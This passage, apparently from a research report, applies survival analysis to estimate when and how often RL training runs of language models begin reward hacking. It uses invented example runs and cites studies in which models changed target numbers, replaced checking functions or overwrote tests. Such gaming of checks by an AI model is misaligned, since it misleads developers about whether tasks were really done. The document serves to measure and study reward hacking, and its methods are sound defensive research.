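The two models in the main test belong to the same family, were trained on the same pool of prompts, and faced the same loophole. SimHack depends on the shared prompts because each number it fits applies to a single prompt, so it has no fitted numbers for prompts that were absent from the small runs.

An exploit that only the larger model can find would be a more serious problem. If the small model never hacks, its runs provide no data for fitting how hacking spreads, and the power prior would use those clean runs to lower the estimated risk for the larger model. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, ten runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model might all have looked clean under a 50% threshold, although the 14-billion-parameter model ended at 65%.

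Sampling the large starting model helps only if the exploit appears in the sample. If none of 1,024 answers to a prompt is a hack, the true rate for that prompt could still be as high as 0.3%. SimHack replaces a zero rate with a small positive number because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The number chosen determines how far the prompt is from a 50% hack rate: 6.9 log-odds units for one in a thousand, and 13.8 for one in a million.

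The larger model may also use a different exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, the three-billion-parameter model changed the target number to one it could reach. After fine-tuning on data in which 1.2% of examples cheated, the seven-billion-parameter model learned to replace the checking function instead. SimHack would count both as hacking and treat them as spreading in the same way. Before relying on small runs, the developer should read a sample of the large model's hacks and check that the small model produced the same kinds. One real run of the large model is also worth doing. An onset far outside the simulated range would be good evidence that the small-model results don't transfer, though an onset inside it would be only weak support that they do.

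## Survival analysis of the time to hacking

Survival analysis estimates p for every horizon at once, using the time at which each run hacked or, if it stayed clean, how long it ran. Statisticians use it for questions such as how long patients live after an operation. A count such as "six of ten runs hacked" leaves out when the runs hacked, and it can't properly combine runs of different lengths. Clean runs of 200 and 400 steps count equally, although the longer one is stronger evidence.

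### Survival and hazard

Let X be the onset step of a new run. The survival function is the probability that the run is still clean after step t:

S(t) = P(X > t).

The per-run exploit probability is its complement:

p(T) = 1 − S(T).

Since S(t) can only fall as t increases, p(T) can only rise, and a per-run probability without a horizon has no definite value.

The hazard is the chance that hacking begins at step t in a run that has been clean until then:

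h(t) = P(X = t | X ≥ t).

To be clean after step t, a run has to get through every step up to t, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The cumulative hazard H(t) is the sum h(1) + … + h(t). When the hazard at each step is small, S(t) is close to e^(−H(t)). For example, a constant hazard of 0.002 per step gives H(400) = 0.8 and p(400) = 55%.

The hazard usually changes during training. If the onset criterion requires widespread hacking, the hazard is close to zero in the first few steps, because a rare exploit takes time to spread. It may jump when training reaches problems that are easier to hack, and it may fall near the end of a run if the learning rate falls.

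### Censored runs

A run that is clean when observation ends is right-censored. Its onset comes after its last step, if it comes at all. Suppose that ten runs of one recipe, each planned for 400 steps, give these invented results:

- six runs start hacking, at steps 80, 95, 110, 150, 210 and 320;
- four runs are still clean at step 400.

Dropping the four clean runs gives an average onset of 161 and makes p appear to be 100%, because every remaining run hacked. Recording each clean run's last step as its onset, as Deng and colleagues do when they score predictions, raises the average to 257 and makes all ten runs appear to have hacked by step 400. This average also depends on how long the developer trains. If the same four runs had stayed clean until step 800, it would have been 417, even with the same six onsets.

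Comparisons between recipes have the same problem. Wong and colleagues found that hacking began an average of 70 steps later on easy problems, where 40% of runs did not hack. If that average covers only the runs that hacked, it understates the difference between the two recipes.

The bias can be much worse when runs have different lengths. Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, give an example with 100 items observed for two years and 1,000 observed for one. In the first group, 30 items survive the first year and 15 of those survive the second. In the second group, 250 survive their only year. Leaving out those 250 gives a two-year survival estimate of 15 in 850, or 1.8%. The better estimate uses each group for the period it covers. It multiplies the first-year survival rate, 280 in 1,100 (25.5%), by the second-year rate, 15 in 30 (50%), which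 gives 12.7%.

The opposite error is to assume that every subject whose follow-up stopped early survived to the end. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* notes that this makes survival look too high, which for training runs would make p look too low. Runs in real datasets of hacking do differ in length. In the Lazy environment of Deng and colleagues, the longest runs had 400 steps, but the smaller model's ten runs had only 3,602 steps in total, so some must have ended early.

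### The Kaplan-Meier curve

Kaplan and Meier's estimate applies the two-year calculation at every observed onset. If n(j) runs are still clean and under observation just before step t(j), and d(j) of them start hacking there, then

Ŝ(t) = product of (n(j) − d(j)) / n(j) over all onset steps t(j) ≤ t.

If one run starts hacking and another ends clean at the same step, the usual convention puts the onset first, so the clean run still counts in n(j). The ten invented runs give this curve:

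| Onset step | Runs at risk | Factor | Ŝ(t) | Estimate of p(t) | 95% interval for p(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.003–0.45 |
| 95 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.03–0.56 |
| 110 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.7 | 30% | 0.07–0.65 |
| 150 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.12–0.74 |
| 210 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.19–0.81 |
| 320 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.26–0.88 |

The curve is flat between onsets. It reaches 0.5 at step 210, the usual estimate of the median onset. The curve is undefined after step 400, so without further assumptions the estimate of p(800) can only be narrowed to between 60% and 100%. The flat stretch from step 320 to step 400 does not by itself mean that the remaining runs are immune.

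Because no run stopped being observed before step 400, these estimates are just the number of hacked runs divided by ten. The method gives a different result when a run ends early. Suppose a hardware fault had ended one of the clean runs at step 130. Six runs would then be at risk at step 150 instead of seven, and the last three factors would be 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4. Multiplying them by 0.7 gives Ŝ(400) = 0.35, so p(400) is 65%. Counting the lost run as clean would give 60%, and dropping it would give 67%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that the lost run would have behaved like the other six runs still clean at step 130. Three of those six hacked, so the lost run counts as half a hacked run.

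The same kind of curve can describe hacking without training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* ran 20 sequences of ten Wordle games for each of three models, and plots the share of sequences in which the model had used the exploit by each game. The plot therefore measures time in games instead of training steps.

### Intervals around the curve

Most software computes an interval around the Kaplan-Meier curve from Greenwood's variance formula:

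Var(Ŝ(t)) ≈ Ŝ(t)² × Σ d(j) / (n(j) × (n(j) − d(j))).

If no runs are lost early, Greenwood's formula for the variance reduces to Ŝ(1 − Ŝ)/n. Ŝ ± 1.96 standard errors is then the Wald interval and has all of its faults. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* warns that Greenwood's formula underestimates the variance.

*Pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution with small samples* (Fay, Brittain and Proschan, 2013) proposed the beta product confidence procedure for such cases. If n runs are still clean just after one onset, the fraction of survival probability that remains at the next onset follows a Beta(n, 1) distribution, the distribution of the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Multiplying these fractions gives the distribution of S at each onset. The upper limit for S(t) is the 97.5th percentile of the product up to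 the last onset before t. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile after multiplying by one more factor, for the next onset.

When no runs are lost early, the procedure gives the Clopper-Pearson interval at every step, according to *bpcp package for pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution*, a note introducing software for it. The table therefore shows the Clopper-Pearson intervals for one to six hacked runs out of ten. With the fault at step 130, the interval for p(400) becomes about 0.29 to 0.92.

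The procedure guarantees coverage only for certain patterns of censoring, but in simulations it reached at least the stated level whenever censoring was independent of onset. *Nonparametric generalized fiducial inference for survival functions under censoring* (2017) excluded methods that rely on large samples from a comparison with heavy censoring because their coverage had failed there in earlier simulations. The procedure also has a mid-p version, and *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint* (2026) reports that intervals built from either version remain sensible in small samples and when an estimated survival is 0 or 1.

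Ten runs also give only an imprecise estimate of the median onset. A step is a plausible median if the interval for p at that step contains 0.5. This is true of every step from 95 to 400 but of no earlier step, so the 95% interval for the median starts at 95 and has no upper end within the data.

Each interval is valid for one step chosen in advance, not for the whole curve. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* simulated 1,000 samples of 200 observations and found that the true curve left the 95% limits at some point in 61.2% of them, so a claim about the whole curve needs a wider band. A developer who plans to make a claim about p at a particular horizon should choose that horizon before looking at the curve.

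### A constant hazard and its rivals

Predictions beyond step 400 require an assumption about the shape of the hazard. The simplest is that it is constant. A run that hacks at step x then contributes h × e^(−hx) to the likelihood, and a run that is clean at its last step c contributes e^(−hc). For the ten runs, the product is

h⁶ × e^(−2,565h),

where 2,565 is the total number of run-steps at risk: 965 from the hacked runs up to their onsets and 1,600 from the clean ones. The likelihood is highest at

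h = 6 / 2,565 = 0.0023 per step.

This implies that 61% of runs hack by step 400 and 85% by step 800. Dropping the clean runs would have left 965 run-steps and raised the estimated hazard to 0.0062, more than two and a half times the estimate that includes them.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of onsets, here six, however many run-steps there are. Treating that number as a Poisson count gives an approximate 95% interval for the hazard of 0.00086 to 0.0051. The corresponding interval for p(400) is 29% to 87%, hardly narrower than the 26% to 88% obtained without any assumption about the hazard. For p(800) it is 50% to 98%, which is valid only if the hazard stays constant for another 400 steps.

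Two common alternatives let the hazard change. The Weibull model has

S(t) = exp(−(t/b)^a).

The Weibull model's hazard rises over time if its shape a is above 1, falls if a is below 1 and is constant if a is 1. The log-normal model assumes that the logarithm of the onset time is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so its hazard first rises and later falls. For the ten runs, the best Weibull fit has a = 1.26 and scale b = 399, and the best log-normal fit has a median of 279 steps and σ = 0.96.

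| Method | p(200) | p(400) | p(800) | p(1,600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-Meier | 40% | 60% | undefined | undefined |
| Constant hazard | 37% | 61% | 85% | 98% |
| Weibull | 34% | 63% | 91% | 99.7% |
| Log-normal | 36% | 65% | 86% | 97% |

The three models' estimates of the share of runs still clean differ by four percentage points at step 400, where there are data to constrain them. By step 1,600, the estimated share is 3.5% under the log-normal model and 0.3% under the Weibull model. A run that is clean at step 400 has a 61% chance of hacking by step 800 under the constant-hazard and log-normal models, and a 76% chance under the Weibull model.

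Ten runs are too few to tell which model is right. The data are about twice as probable under the best log-normal model as under the best Weibull model, which is weak evidence for the log-normal. The data are compatible with a Weibull shape anywhere from 0.56 to 2.3, so the hazard could be falling or rising steeply. Refitting the scale with the shape fixed at each end of that range gives a p(800) of 69% or 99.8%.

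All three models could also be wrong. Four of Wong and colleagues' ten runs on easy problems were clean at step 400, and extending the runs to 800 steps barely changed the hack rates. If 60% of runs hack in the first 400 steps and the hazard stays constant, 60% of the clean runs should hack in the next 400, and the chance that all four stay clean is 2.6%. So probably either the hazard in those runs had fallen sharply or some of them could not hack at all. A developer who needs p(800) should therefore train at least a few runs for 800 steps instead of relying on a curve fitted to the first 400.

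### Onsets between checkpoints

If a developer tests only saved checkpoints, the onset is interval-censored: the run was clean at step l and hacking at step r. The probability of that observation is S(l) − S(r), so the likelihood for all runs is

L = product of [S(l) − S(r)] over hacked runs × product of S(c) over clean runs.

Any of the models above can supply S. With checkpoints every 50 steps, the invented onsets fall in the intervals 50–100 (two), 100–150 (two), 200–250 and 300–350. For a constant hazard, the likelihood becomes

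e^(−2,400h) × (1 − e^(−50h))⁶,

which is highest at h = 0.00236, almost the same as the 0.00234 from exact onsets. Recording each onset at the later checkpoint would give 0.00222. Even checkpoints only every 200 steps would give 0.00235 with the correct likelihood. Frequent checkpoints are thus unnecessary for estimating an average hazard, but they are needed to see its shape.

When all runs share the same checkpoints, a discrete-time model is simpler. It gives each interval j its own hazard, h(j), the chance that a run clean at the start of the interval hacks by its end. The likelihood is

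product over j of h(j)^d(j) × (1 − h(j))^(n(j) − d(j)),

and the estimate of each hazard is d(j)/n(j).

| Steps | Runs at risk | Onsets | Hazard | Clean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 101–200 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 60% |
| 201–300 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 50% |
| 301–400 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 40% |

This is a life table, a method older than the Kaplan-Meier curve. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* explains, for artificial joints, that a life table uses intervals fixed beforehand, while the Kaplan-Meier method sets them so that each contains one event. A run lost partway through an interval usually counts as half a run at risk. With the fault at step 130, the second interval would have 7.5 runs at risk, and the final estimate of p would still be 65%.

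The analyst can also fit the discrete-time model as a logistic regression with one row for each interval that a run entered clean. The example has 29 rows and six onsets. A single hazard for all intervals would be 6/29, or 21%, which gives a p(400) of 60%. The repeated rows are not pseudoreplication here, because each row records only whether a run that was clean so far stayed clean for one more interval. But splitting the runs into 5-step intervals would produce over 500 rows with no additional onsets, so it would add hardly any information about how often runs hack.

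### No onsets at all

If no run hacks in E run-steps and the hazard is constant, the chance of that result is e^(−hE). Setting it to 5% gives the upper bound

h ≤ 3/E,

the rule of three for hazards. Ten clean runs of 400 steps give E = 4,000 and a bound of 0.00075 per step. The corresponding bound on p(400) is 26%, exactly what the count of ten clean runs gave. The constant hazard adds nothing at the tested horizon. It does allow a statement about other horizons, such as at most 45% by step 800.

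The constant-hazard assumption becomes dangerous when E comes from many short runs. Under a constant hazard, ten runs of 400 steps, 40 runs of 100 steps and a single run of 4,000 steps are equally good evidence. But in the invented data, no run hacks before step 80. A developer who trained 50 such runs for 79 steps each would collect 3,950 clean run-steps and conclude that p(400) is at most 26%, although six in ten runs of the recipe hacked by step 400. Onset time also depends on the exploit. Wang and colleagues found that it varied substantially with the judge's bias, so a test long enough to catch one exploit may be too short for another.

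Without the constant-hazard assumption, only runs that reached the horizon help to bound p there. The antimalarial guidance suggests using the exact binomial limit with an effective sample size, which here is the number of runs still under observation. Suppose seven clean runs reach step 400 and three end at step 200 because of hardware faults. The seven full-length runs alone give an upper bound of 35% on p(400). The constant-hazard calculation also counts the 600 steps from the shorter runs and gives a bound of 30%.

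### Crashes, collapses and stopped runs

Treating a lost run as censored is reasonable if the reason for the loss has nothing to do with hacking, such as a power failure. It is not reasonable if the developer stopped the run because its hack rate was climbing, since that run was more likely than the others to hack. Suppose a developer watches ten runs and stops each one when its hack rate passes 30%, before it can reach the onset threshold of 50%. Every stopped run would be censored, no run would have an onset, and p would appear to be zero. The developer can avoid this by letting the runs continue or by using 30% as the threshold.

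Kaplan and Meier point out that it is impossible to tell from the dates of events and losses alone whether the two are dependent, because any observed pattern fits a model in which they are independent as well as many in which they are not. They recommend looking for other information, such as a variable closely related to the cause of the loss. For training runs, the log should therefore record why each run ended.

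A competing event is one that makes hacking impossible or hard to define afterwards. An example is the collapse that Wong and colleagues call degeneration. It was rare overall but affected 40% of runs when the penalty rose in proportion to the monitor's score and was weighted twice as heavily as the correctness reward.

Suppose that four of ten runs collapse at step 60, before any run has hacked, and that three of the other six hack by step 400. There are three defensible answers to how likely hacking is:

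- **30%** is the chance that a new run hacks before it collapses. This is the cumulative incidence.
- **50%** is the Kaplan-Meier estimate when collapsed runs count as censored. It describes a recipe without collapses, on the assumption that the collapsed runs would otherwise have behaved like the rest.
- **70%** is the chance that a run either hacks or collapses, which is the figure Wong and colleagues would report.

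The cumulative incidence multiplies the chance of reaching each onset step without either event by the share that hacks there:

F(t) = Σ A(t(j) − 1) × d(j)/n(j), over onset steps t(j) ≤ t,

where A is the share of runs that have neither hacked nor collapsed. In the example, A is 0.6 just before the first onset and falls by 0.1 at each onset, so each contributes 0.1. A developer who will keep whatever the run produces should use the cumulative incidence, with the chance of collapse beside it. One who plans to fix the collapses first wants the second figure but cannot check its assumption. If none of the collapsed runs would have hacked, the answer would be 30%, and if all of them would have, it would be 70%.

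### Runs that branch from a checkpoint

To save compute, a developer may start several runs from a half-trained model. If that model was clean at step 200, its branches give no information about the chance of hacking before then, so they should count as at risk only from that step. Kaplan and Meier treat such late entries as negative losses, which raise the number at risk instead of lowering it.

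Suppose five branches from one clean checkpoint join the ten invented runs at step 200. One branch hacks at step 250, and the others stay clean until step 400. The number at risk is then 11 at step 210, ten at step 250 and nine at step 320, so

Ŝ(400) = 0.6 × 10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9 = 0.44,

and p(400) is 56%. Counting the branches as full runs would give seven hacked out of 15, or 47%, because it would credit all five with getting through the first 200 steps.

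The calculation corrects the timing, but the branches are still not independent, because they share a parent. A cautious analyst could count each branch as a fifth of a run, which gives a p(400) of 59%, and should base the interval on the number of parents. The analyst should also choose the parent without looking at what happened to it later. Branching from a run because it eventually hacked would inflate the estimate.

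### Choosing the clock

Time is usually measured in training steps, but an analyst could also count rollouts or measure how far the model has moved from its starting point. Kaplan and Meier show that stretching or compressing the time scale in the same way for every run changes where the Kaplan-Meier curve drops but not by how much. At 256 rollouts a step, for example, "50% by step 210" and "50% by 53,760 rollouts" are the same result.

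The choice of time unit matters more when recipes differ. Deng and colleagues found that using more rollouts per prompt can make hacking start at an earlier step. Suppose a run with 256 rollouts per step starts hacking at step 200, and one with 1,024 starts at step 100. The second run starts hacking 100 steps earlier, but after twice as many rollouts (102,400 rather than 51,200). Steps are the natural unit for deciding when to stop a run, and rollouts for comparing how much sampling it takes to find an exploit.

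Fitted models depend on the choice of clock even for a single recipe, because a hazard that is constant per step is not constant on a clock that advances by different amounts at different steps. One such clock adds up the learning rate at each step. If the learning rate follows a cosine curve to zero over 400 steps, the first 200 steps account for 82% of the total. Assuming a constant hazard on this clock gives a p of 53% for the invented recipe at 400 steps and 78% for a run planned for 800. Counting steps instead gives 61% and 85%. Neither clock is correct by definition, so the difference between their forecasts roughly measures how much the choice matters.

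Distance from the starting model is closer to what drives hacking. It is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same text. Using this distance as the clock causes three problems. First, it can decrease, so the analyst must use the largest distance reached so far. Second, hacking itself moves the model, so an onset may appear late on this clock only because the hack had already begun to spread. Third, runs that all stop at step 400 will have covered different distances, so a run that learns slowly is censored at a shorter distance than the others. If slow learning also delays hacking, censoring is no longer independent of onset. Distance is therefore better for explaining differences between runs than as the main clock.

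### Regression with six onsets

A developer may want to know which properties of a run make hacking start earlier. The standard tool is the proportional hazards model, which multiplies a common baseline hazard by a factor for each property:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …).

A coefficient β of 0.69 means that raising x by one doubles the hazard. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of onsets. For a yes-or-no property that divides the runs at risk into two equal groups, the standard error of β is roughly 2/√d, where d is the total number of onsets. With six onsets it is 0.82, so the 95% interval for the hazard ratio runs from one fifth of the estimate to five times the estimate. A property that appears to quadruple the hazard could actually do anything from reducing it by 20% to multiplying it by twenty.

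Adding properties makes chance findings likely. Suppose the developer records ten irrelevant yes-or-no properties, each of which splits the runs five and five. Each property has a 4.8% chance of producing a split in which all five runs on one side hacked and only one on the other side did. If the properties are independent, the chance that at least one produces such a split is 39%. With enough properties, the model can also order the runs perfectly by onset. The likelihood then keeps rising as some coefficient grows, and the software reports an enormous effect or fails to converge.

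Penalised regression prevents such runaway estimates by subtracting a penalty for large coefficients. The ridge version maximizes

log-likelihood − Σ β²/(2s²).

A ridge penalty gives the same estimates as the most probable values in a Bayesian analysis with a normal prior of mean zero and standard deviation s for each coefficient β. Firth's method, another common choice, uses a penalty that depends on the information in the data and keeps the estimates finite even when a property separates the runs perfectly.

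The drawback is that the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Setting s = 0.7 expresses a belief that most properties change the hazard by less than a factor of four in either direction. With this prior, the estimate for the property that appeared to quadruple the hazard shrinks to a factor of 1.8, with a 95% credible interval of about 0.6 to 5. The prior has more weight than the six onsets, and the result still doesn't show whether the property raises or lowers the hazard. A developer with so few onsets should choose one property before training, such as the presence of a countermeasure, and compare two groups of runs with a simpler method such as the log-rank test.

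## Runs that never hack and runs that have not hacked yet

When some runs are still clean at the horizon, it may be that every run of the recipe would hack eventually, with some taking longer than others, or that a share of runs would never hack however long training went on. The difference doesn't affect p(400), but it matters to anyone who plans to train for longer. EleutherAI ran into this ambiguity when it tried many variants of reinforcement learning and found that models learned to hack "very slowly, if at all" unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

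### The mixture cure model

Cancer statisticians have the same problem. At the end of a study, a cured patient looks the same as one who will relapse later. Boag published a method for estimating the cured proportion in 1949, and Berkson and Gage developed the approach further in 1952. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, describe the resulting mixture cure model. For training runs it becomes

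S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S₀(t).

Here c is the fraction of runs that never hack, and S₀ is the survival function of the runs that eventually do. As t grows, S₀ falls to zero and S levels off at c. If c is zero, every run hacks eventually. The model estimates the share of runs that will never hack, but it doesn't identify which of the runs that haven't hacked yet belong to that share. c is also different from a prior probability that p = 0, which expresses doubt about whether the recipe can produce hacking at all.

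### Why a fixed horizon leaves both possible

Suppose a developer had trained so many 400-step runs that S(t) was known exactly up to step 400, where 40% of runs were clean. For any c from 0 to 40%, the developer could set

S₀(t) = (S(t) − c) / (1 − c)

for the first 400 steps. This is a valid survival function, because it starts at 1 and never rises, and it reproduces the observed curve perfectly. With c = 0, all the clean runs are merely late. With c = 40%, none of them will ever hack. More runs of 400 steps wouldn't help, because the two explanations differ only after step 400.

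An analyst can still estimate c by assuming a shape for S₀, but the estimate then depends on that shape. The table compares four models fitted to the ten invented runs from the survival analysis, six of which hacked between steps 80 and 320. The comparison uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. Lower values are better.

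| Onset model | Estimate of c | AIC | p(400) | p(800) | Clean runs that would still hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0, by assumption | 86.7 | 61% | 85% | 100% |
| Constant hazard plus immune runs | 14% | 88.7 | 60% | 78% | 64% |
| Log-normal | 0, by assumption | 86.8 | 65% | 86% | 100% |
| Log-normal plus immune runs | 38% | 86.9 | 60% | 61% | 4% |

Three of the four models have almost the same AIC, so there is no statistical reason to prefer one. But two of them imply that 100% of the clean runs would hack with more training, and the third implies 4%. The log-normal distribution has a long tail, so it can account for the four clean runs as ones that would hack later. When the model also allows immune runs, it classifies nearly all of the clean runs as immune. Even if the analyst knew that the hackable runs had a constant hazard, an approximate 95% interval for c would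 run from 0 to 64%.

### Sufficient follow-up

The height of the plateau is a reliable estimate of the share of immune runs only if observation continues at least until the latest step at which a hackable run could start hacking. Maller and Zhou worked out this condition in the 1990s, and statisticians call it sufficient follow-up. If observation ends earlier, the plateau also includes hackable runs that haven't started hacking yet, and *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) notes that the usual estimate of the hackable share is then too low. For the ten invented runs, that estimate is 60%.

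*Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) explains that the usual check is to look for a long plateau with many censored observations. In the invented data, the plateau lasts 80 steps and contains four runs. Under the fitted constant hazard, four clean runs would have a 47% chance of all getting through 80 steps without hacking, so a plateau of this length means very little.

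Formal tests compare the plateau with the period just before it. Let N be the number of onsets in a window that ends at the last onset and is as long as the plateau. Many onsets in that window, followed by none in the plateau, suggest that hacking has stopped. Here the window covers steps 240 to 320 and contains only the onset at step 320, so N = 1. One of Maller and Zhou's tests calculates

(1 − N/n)^n,

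and accepts follow-up as sufficient if the result is below 0.05. With N = 1 and n = 10, it is 0.35. Three onsets in the window would have been enough to pass, but Mudunkotuwa and colleagues warn that this test can pass too many datasets whose follow-up is insufficient.

A later version of the test requires N to exceed 9.41, so it needs at least ten late onsets. Ten runs can't produce ten late onsets and also leave some runs clean. The cut-off comes from a large-sample approximation. *Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data* (Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar, 2021) also gives the exact distribution for finite samples, but even with the right cut-off, the invented runs include only one late onset.

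Mudunkotuwa and colleagues' main example shows how much more data medical researchers have. It covers 261 leukaemia patients followed for up to 7.3 years, and the last relapse, death or treatment failure came after 4.6 years. The window contained 19 events, so the data passed the test. The estimated cure fraction was 32%, with a 95% interval of 27% to 38%. When the researchers cut the data off at one year, the plateau disappeared.

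They also describe RECeUS, a method that first compares models with and without a cured group by AIC and continues only if a cure model has the lowest AIC. It then requires the cured fraction c to be above 2.5% and the ratio S₀(T)/S(T) to be below 0.05, so that few hackable runs have still not hacked by the horizon. Of the four models in the table, the constant-hazard model without immune runs has the lowest AIC, so RECeUS would reject a cure model at the first stage. Even the log-normal model with 38% immune runs would narrowly fail the last requirement, with a ratio of 0.06.

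Under the log-normal or constant-hazard model, S₀ never reaches zero, so no finite horizon strictly satisfies Maller and Zhou's condition. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* therefore proposes "practically" sufficient follow-up, which allows a small share of hackable subjects to remain. This is a sensible goal for training runs, but the analyst still has to show that the remaining share is small.

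Researchers must also observe subjects the same way throughout follow-up. In a transplant study of 48 patients that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues examined, active monitoring lasted one year, but the longest follow-up was 1.6 years. A cure model looked inappropriate when they used all the data, but appropriate when they used only the first year. A developer who labels every rollout until step 400 and then tests only the final model at step 800 could have a similar problem, because the final test can miss hacking that starts after step 400 and stops before step 800.

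### Slow runs that look immune

A falling hazard can come from differences between runs whose individual hazards are constant, so it doesn't prove that some runs are immune. Suppose 60% of runs have a hazard of 0.01 per step and 40% have a hazard of 0.0002. The high-hazard runs tend to start hacking first, so low-hazard runs make up a growing share of those that haven't hacked yet, and the average hazard among them falls.

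| Step | Runs still clean | Average hazard among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.0061 |
| 100 | 61% | 0.0037 |
| 200 | 47% | 0.0019 |
| 400 | 38% | 0.0005 |
| 800 | 34% | 0.0002 |

In general, if a share w(i) of runs has hazard λ(i), the average among runs still clean at step t is

Σ w(i) λ(i) e^(−λ(i)t) / Σ w(i) e^(−λ(i)t).

The average hazard among runs that have not yet hacked falls at a rate equal to the variance of their hazards, so it keeps falling until those runs all have the same hazard. A group of runs that never hack is the special case in which one of the hazards is zero.

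With these numbers, 62% of runs hack by step 400 and 66% by step 800. A developer could easily mistake the remaining runs for immune ones, although 95% of all runs would hack by step 10,000. Runs could have such different hazards if each seed shuffles the data differently, since problem order can strongly affect hacking. Hazards could also differ this way if, by chance, the model in some runs learns to solve many problems early on, before it samples a hack.

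### Reasons for late hacking

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend asking experts whether a cure is plausible before fitting any model. For training runs, this means asking what could prevent a run that has not hacked yet from ever hacking.

The main reason to expect late hacking is that the model keeps sampling. Another 400 steps add about 100,000 rollouts, and any successful hack among them could start to make hacking more common. Wong and colleagues also apply a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Because the starting model occasionally hacks, this penalty helps keep the behaviour from disappearing completely.

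Rare exploits can take especially long to find. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why two of their CHERRL settings stayed clean, and suggest those runs may have needed many more steps. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a possible late onset in a sweep of 16 runs, each with a different combination of model and training rewards. Only one run, of Qwen3-4B, looked broken. It changed abruptly around step 400, so all 16 runs would have looked clean if training had stopped a little earlier. The other three Qwen3-4B runs stayed flat throughout.

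### Reasons a run might stay clean

A falling learning rate can prevent an exploit from spreading even if the model finds it. Wong and colleagues used a cosine schedule with ten warm-up steps. If the rate falls to zero at step 400, the last 100 steps contribute only 2.5% of the learning rate summed over the run. A hack that first appears at step 350 would still receive full reward, but the updates would be too small to make it much more common.

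The model may also stop exploring. Wong and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes unlikely words even less likely. A word one-thousandth as likely as the top word becomes about one nineteen-thousandth as likely. They also set top-p to 0.95, which keeps only the most likely words that together make up 95% of the probability. If training pushed every word that could begin a test overwrite below that cut-off, the model could not sample the hack. The hazard would then be zero, though later updates could bring those words back.

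Correct behaviour can also become entrenched. The more often the model solves a problem, the smaller the advantage a hack on that problem has. Wong and colleagues suggest that correct answers therefore regularize against hacking, which would make a clean run safer as it solves more problems. But the protection is incomplete, because when the model can't solve a problem, a hack may still be the only answer that earns reward.

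Training for more steps doesn't necessarily expose the model to new situations. Each training set in the coding environment has 992 problems, so a 400-step run goes through its set about 6.5 times and samples roughly 100 answers per problem. Another 400 steps would repeat the same problems. If the model is likely to find an exploit on one particular problem, it has therefore already had several chances to do so by step 400.

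### Extending the runs to 800 steps

The most direct way to test whether a clean run would hack later is to keep training it. On the easy problem set, six of Wong and colleagues' ten unprotected runs had hacked by step 400. To check whether easier problems had only delayed hacking, they extended all their runs on this set to 800 steps and tested the models again. Each seed's hack rate changed only marginally, and the average didn't change. They concluded that training had converged and that a short training window did not explain the lower rate of hacking.

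The invented data also have six hacked and four clean runs. Under the constant hazard fitted to them, the chance that all four clean runs go another 400 steps without hacking is 2%. But at the low end of the hazard's 95% interval the chance is 25%, so it would not be surprising if all four stayed clean.

The answer also depends on the learning rate during the extension. Wong and colleagues give the cosine schedule for the standard runs but don't say whether the learning rate in the extension restarted, followed a longer curve or stayed near zero. The next table compares these cases. Its last three rows assume that the hazard is proportional to the learning rate and that the original schedule fell to zero at step 400.

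| Assumption for steps 401–800 | Chance that four runs stay clean, fitted hazard | Same, low end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard per step | 2% | 25% |
| Cosine schedule restarts from its peak | 5% | 33% |
| Rate jumps to the second half of an 800-step cosine | 33% | 67% |
| Rate stays at zero | 100% | 100% |

If the learning rate stayed at zero during the extension, the models couldn't change, so their hack rates would have stayed the same whether or not further learning leads to hacking. If the schedule restarted, the extension was a demanding test, with as much learning as the original run, and the unchanged hack rates are a real finding.

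If the schedule did not weaken the test, averaging over the uncertainty in the hazard raises the chance that all four runs stay clean under a constant hazard from 2% to about 5%. Immune runs would certainly stay clean, so the result favours immunity over a constant hazard by about 18 to 1. With the slow group's hazard of 0.0002 per step from the earlier example, all four runs would stay clean 73% of the time, so the result shifts the odds towards immunity over the slow group by a factor of only 1.4.

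Four runs are also too few to estimate the hazard precisely. By the exact formula for zero events, the chance that a run clean at step 400 hacks by step 800 could be as high as 53%. If p(400) were exactly 60%, p(800) could then be as high as 81%. The extension makes a sharp rise in hacking after step 400 less plausible and supports Wong and colleagues' view that the easy problems did more than delay hacking, but it doesn't establish that 40% of runs would never hack.

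### Never under this schedule

A never-hacking fraction doesn't require two kinds of run. Suppose all runs are equally vulnerable and the hazard is proportional to the learning rate. If the learning rate falls to zero, the cumulative hazard H(t) stops growing at some finite value H(∞). The share of runs that never hack is then

c = e^(−H(∞)).

For the invented data, this gives a c of 47%. Those clean runs stay clean because learning ends before hacking begins, not because any of them is immune. Models in which the cumulative hazard levels off like this are called non-mixture cure models, and on data from a single schedule they can look just like the mixture model.

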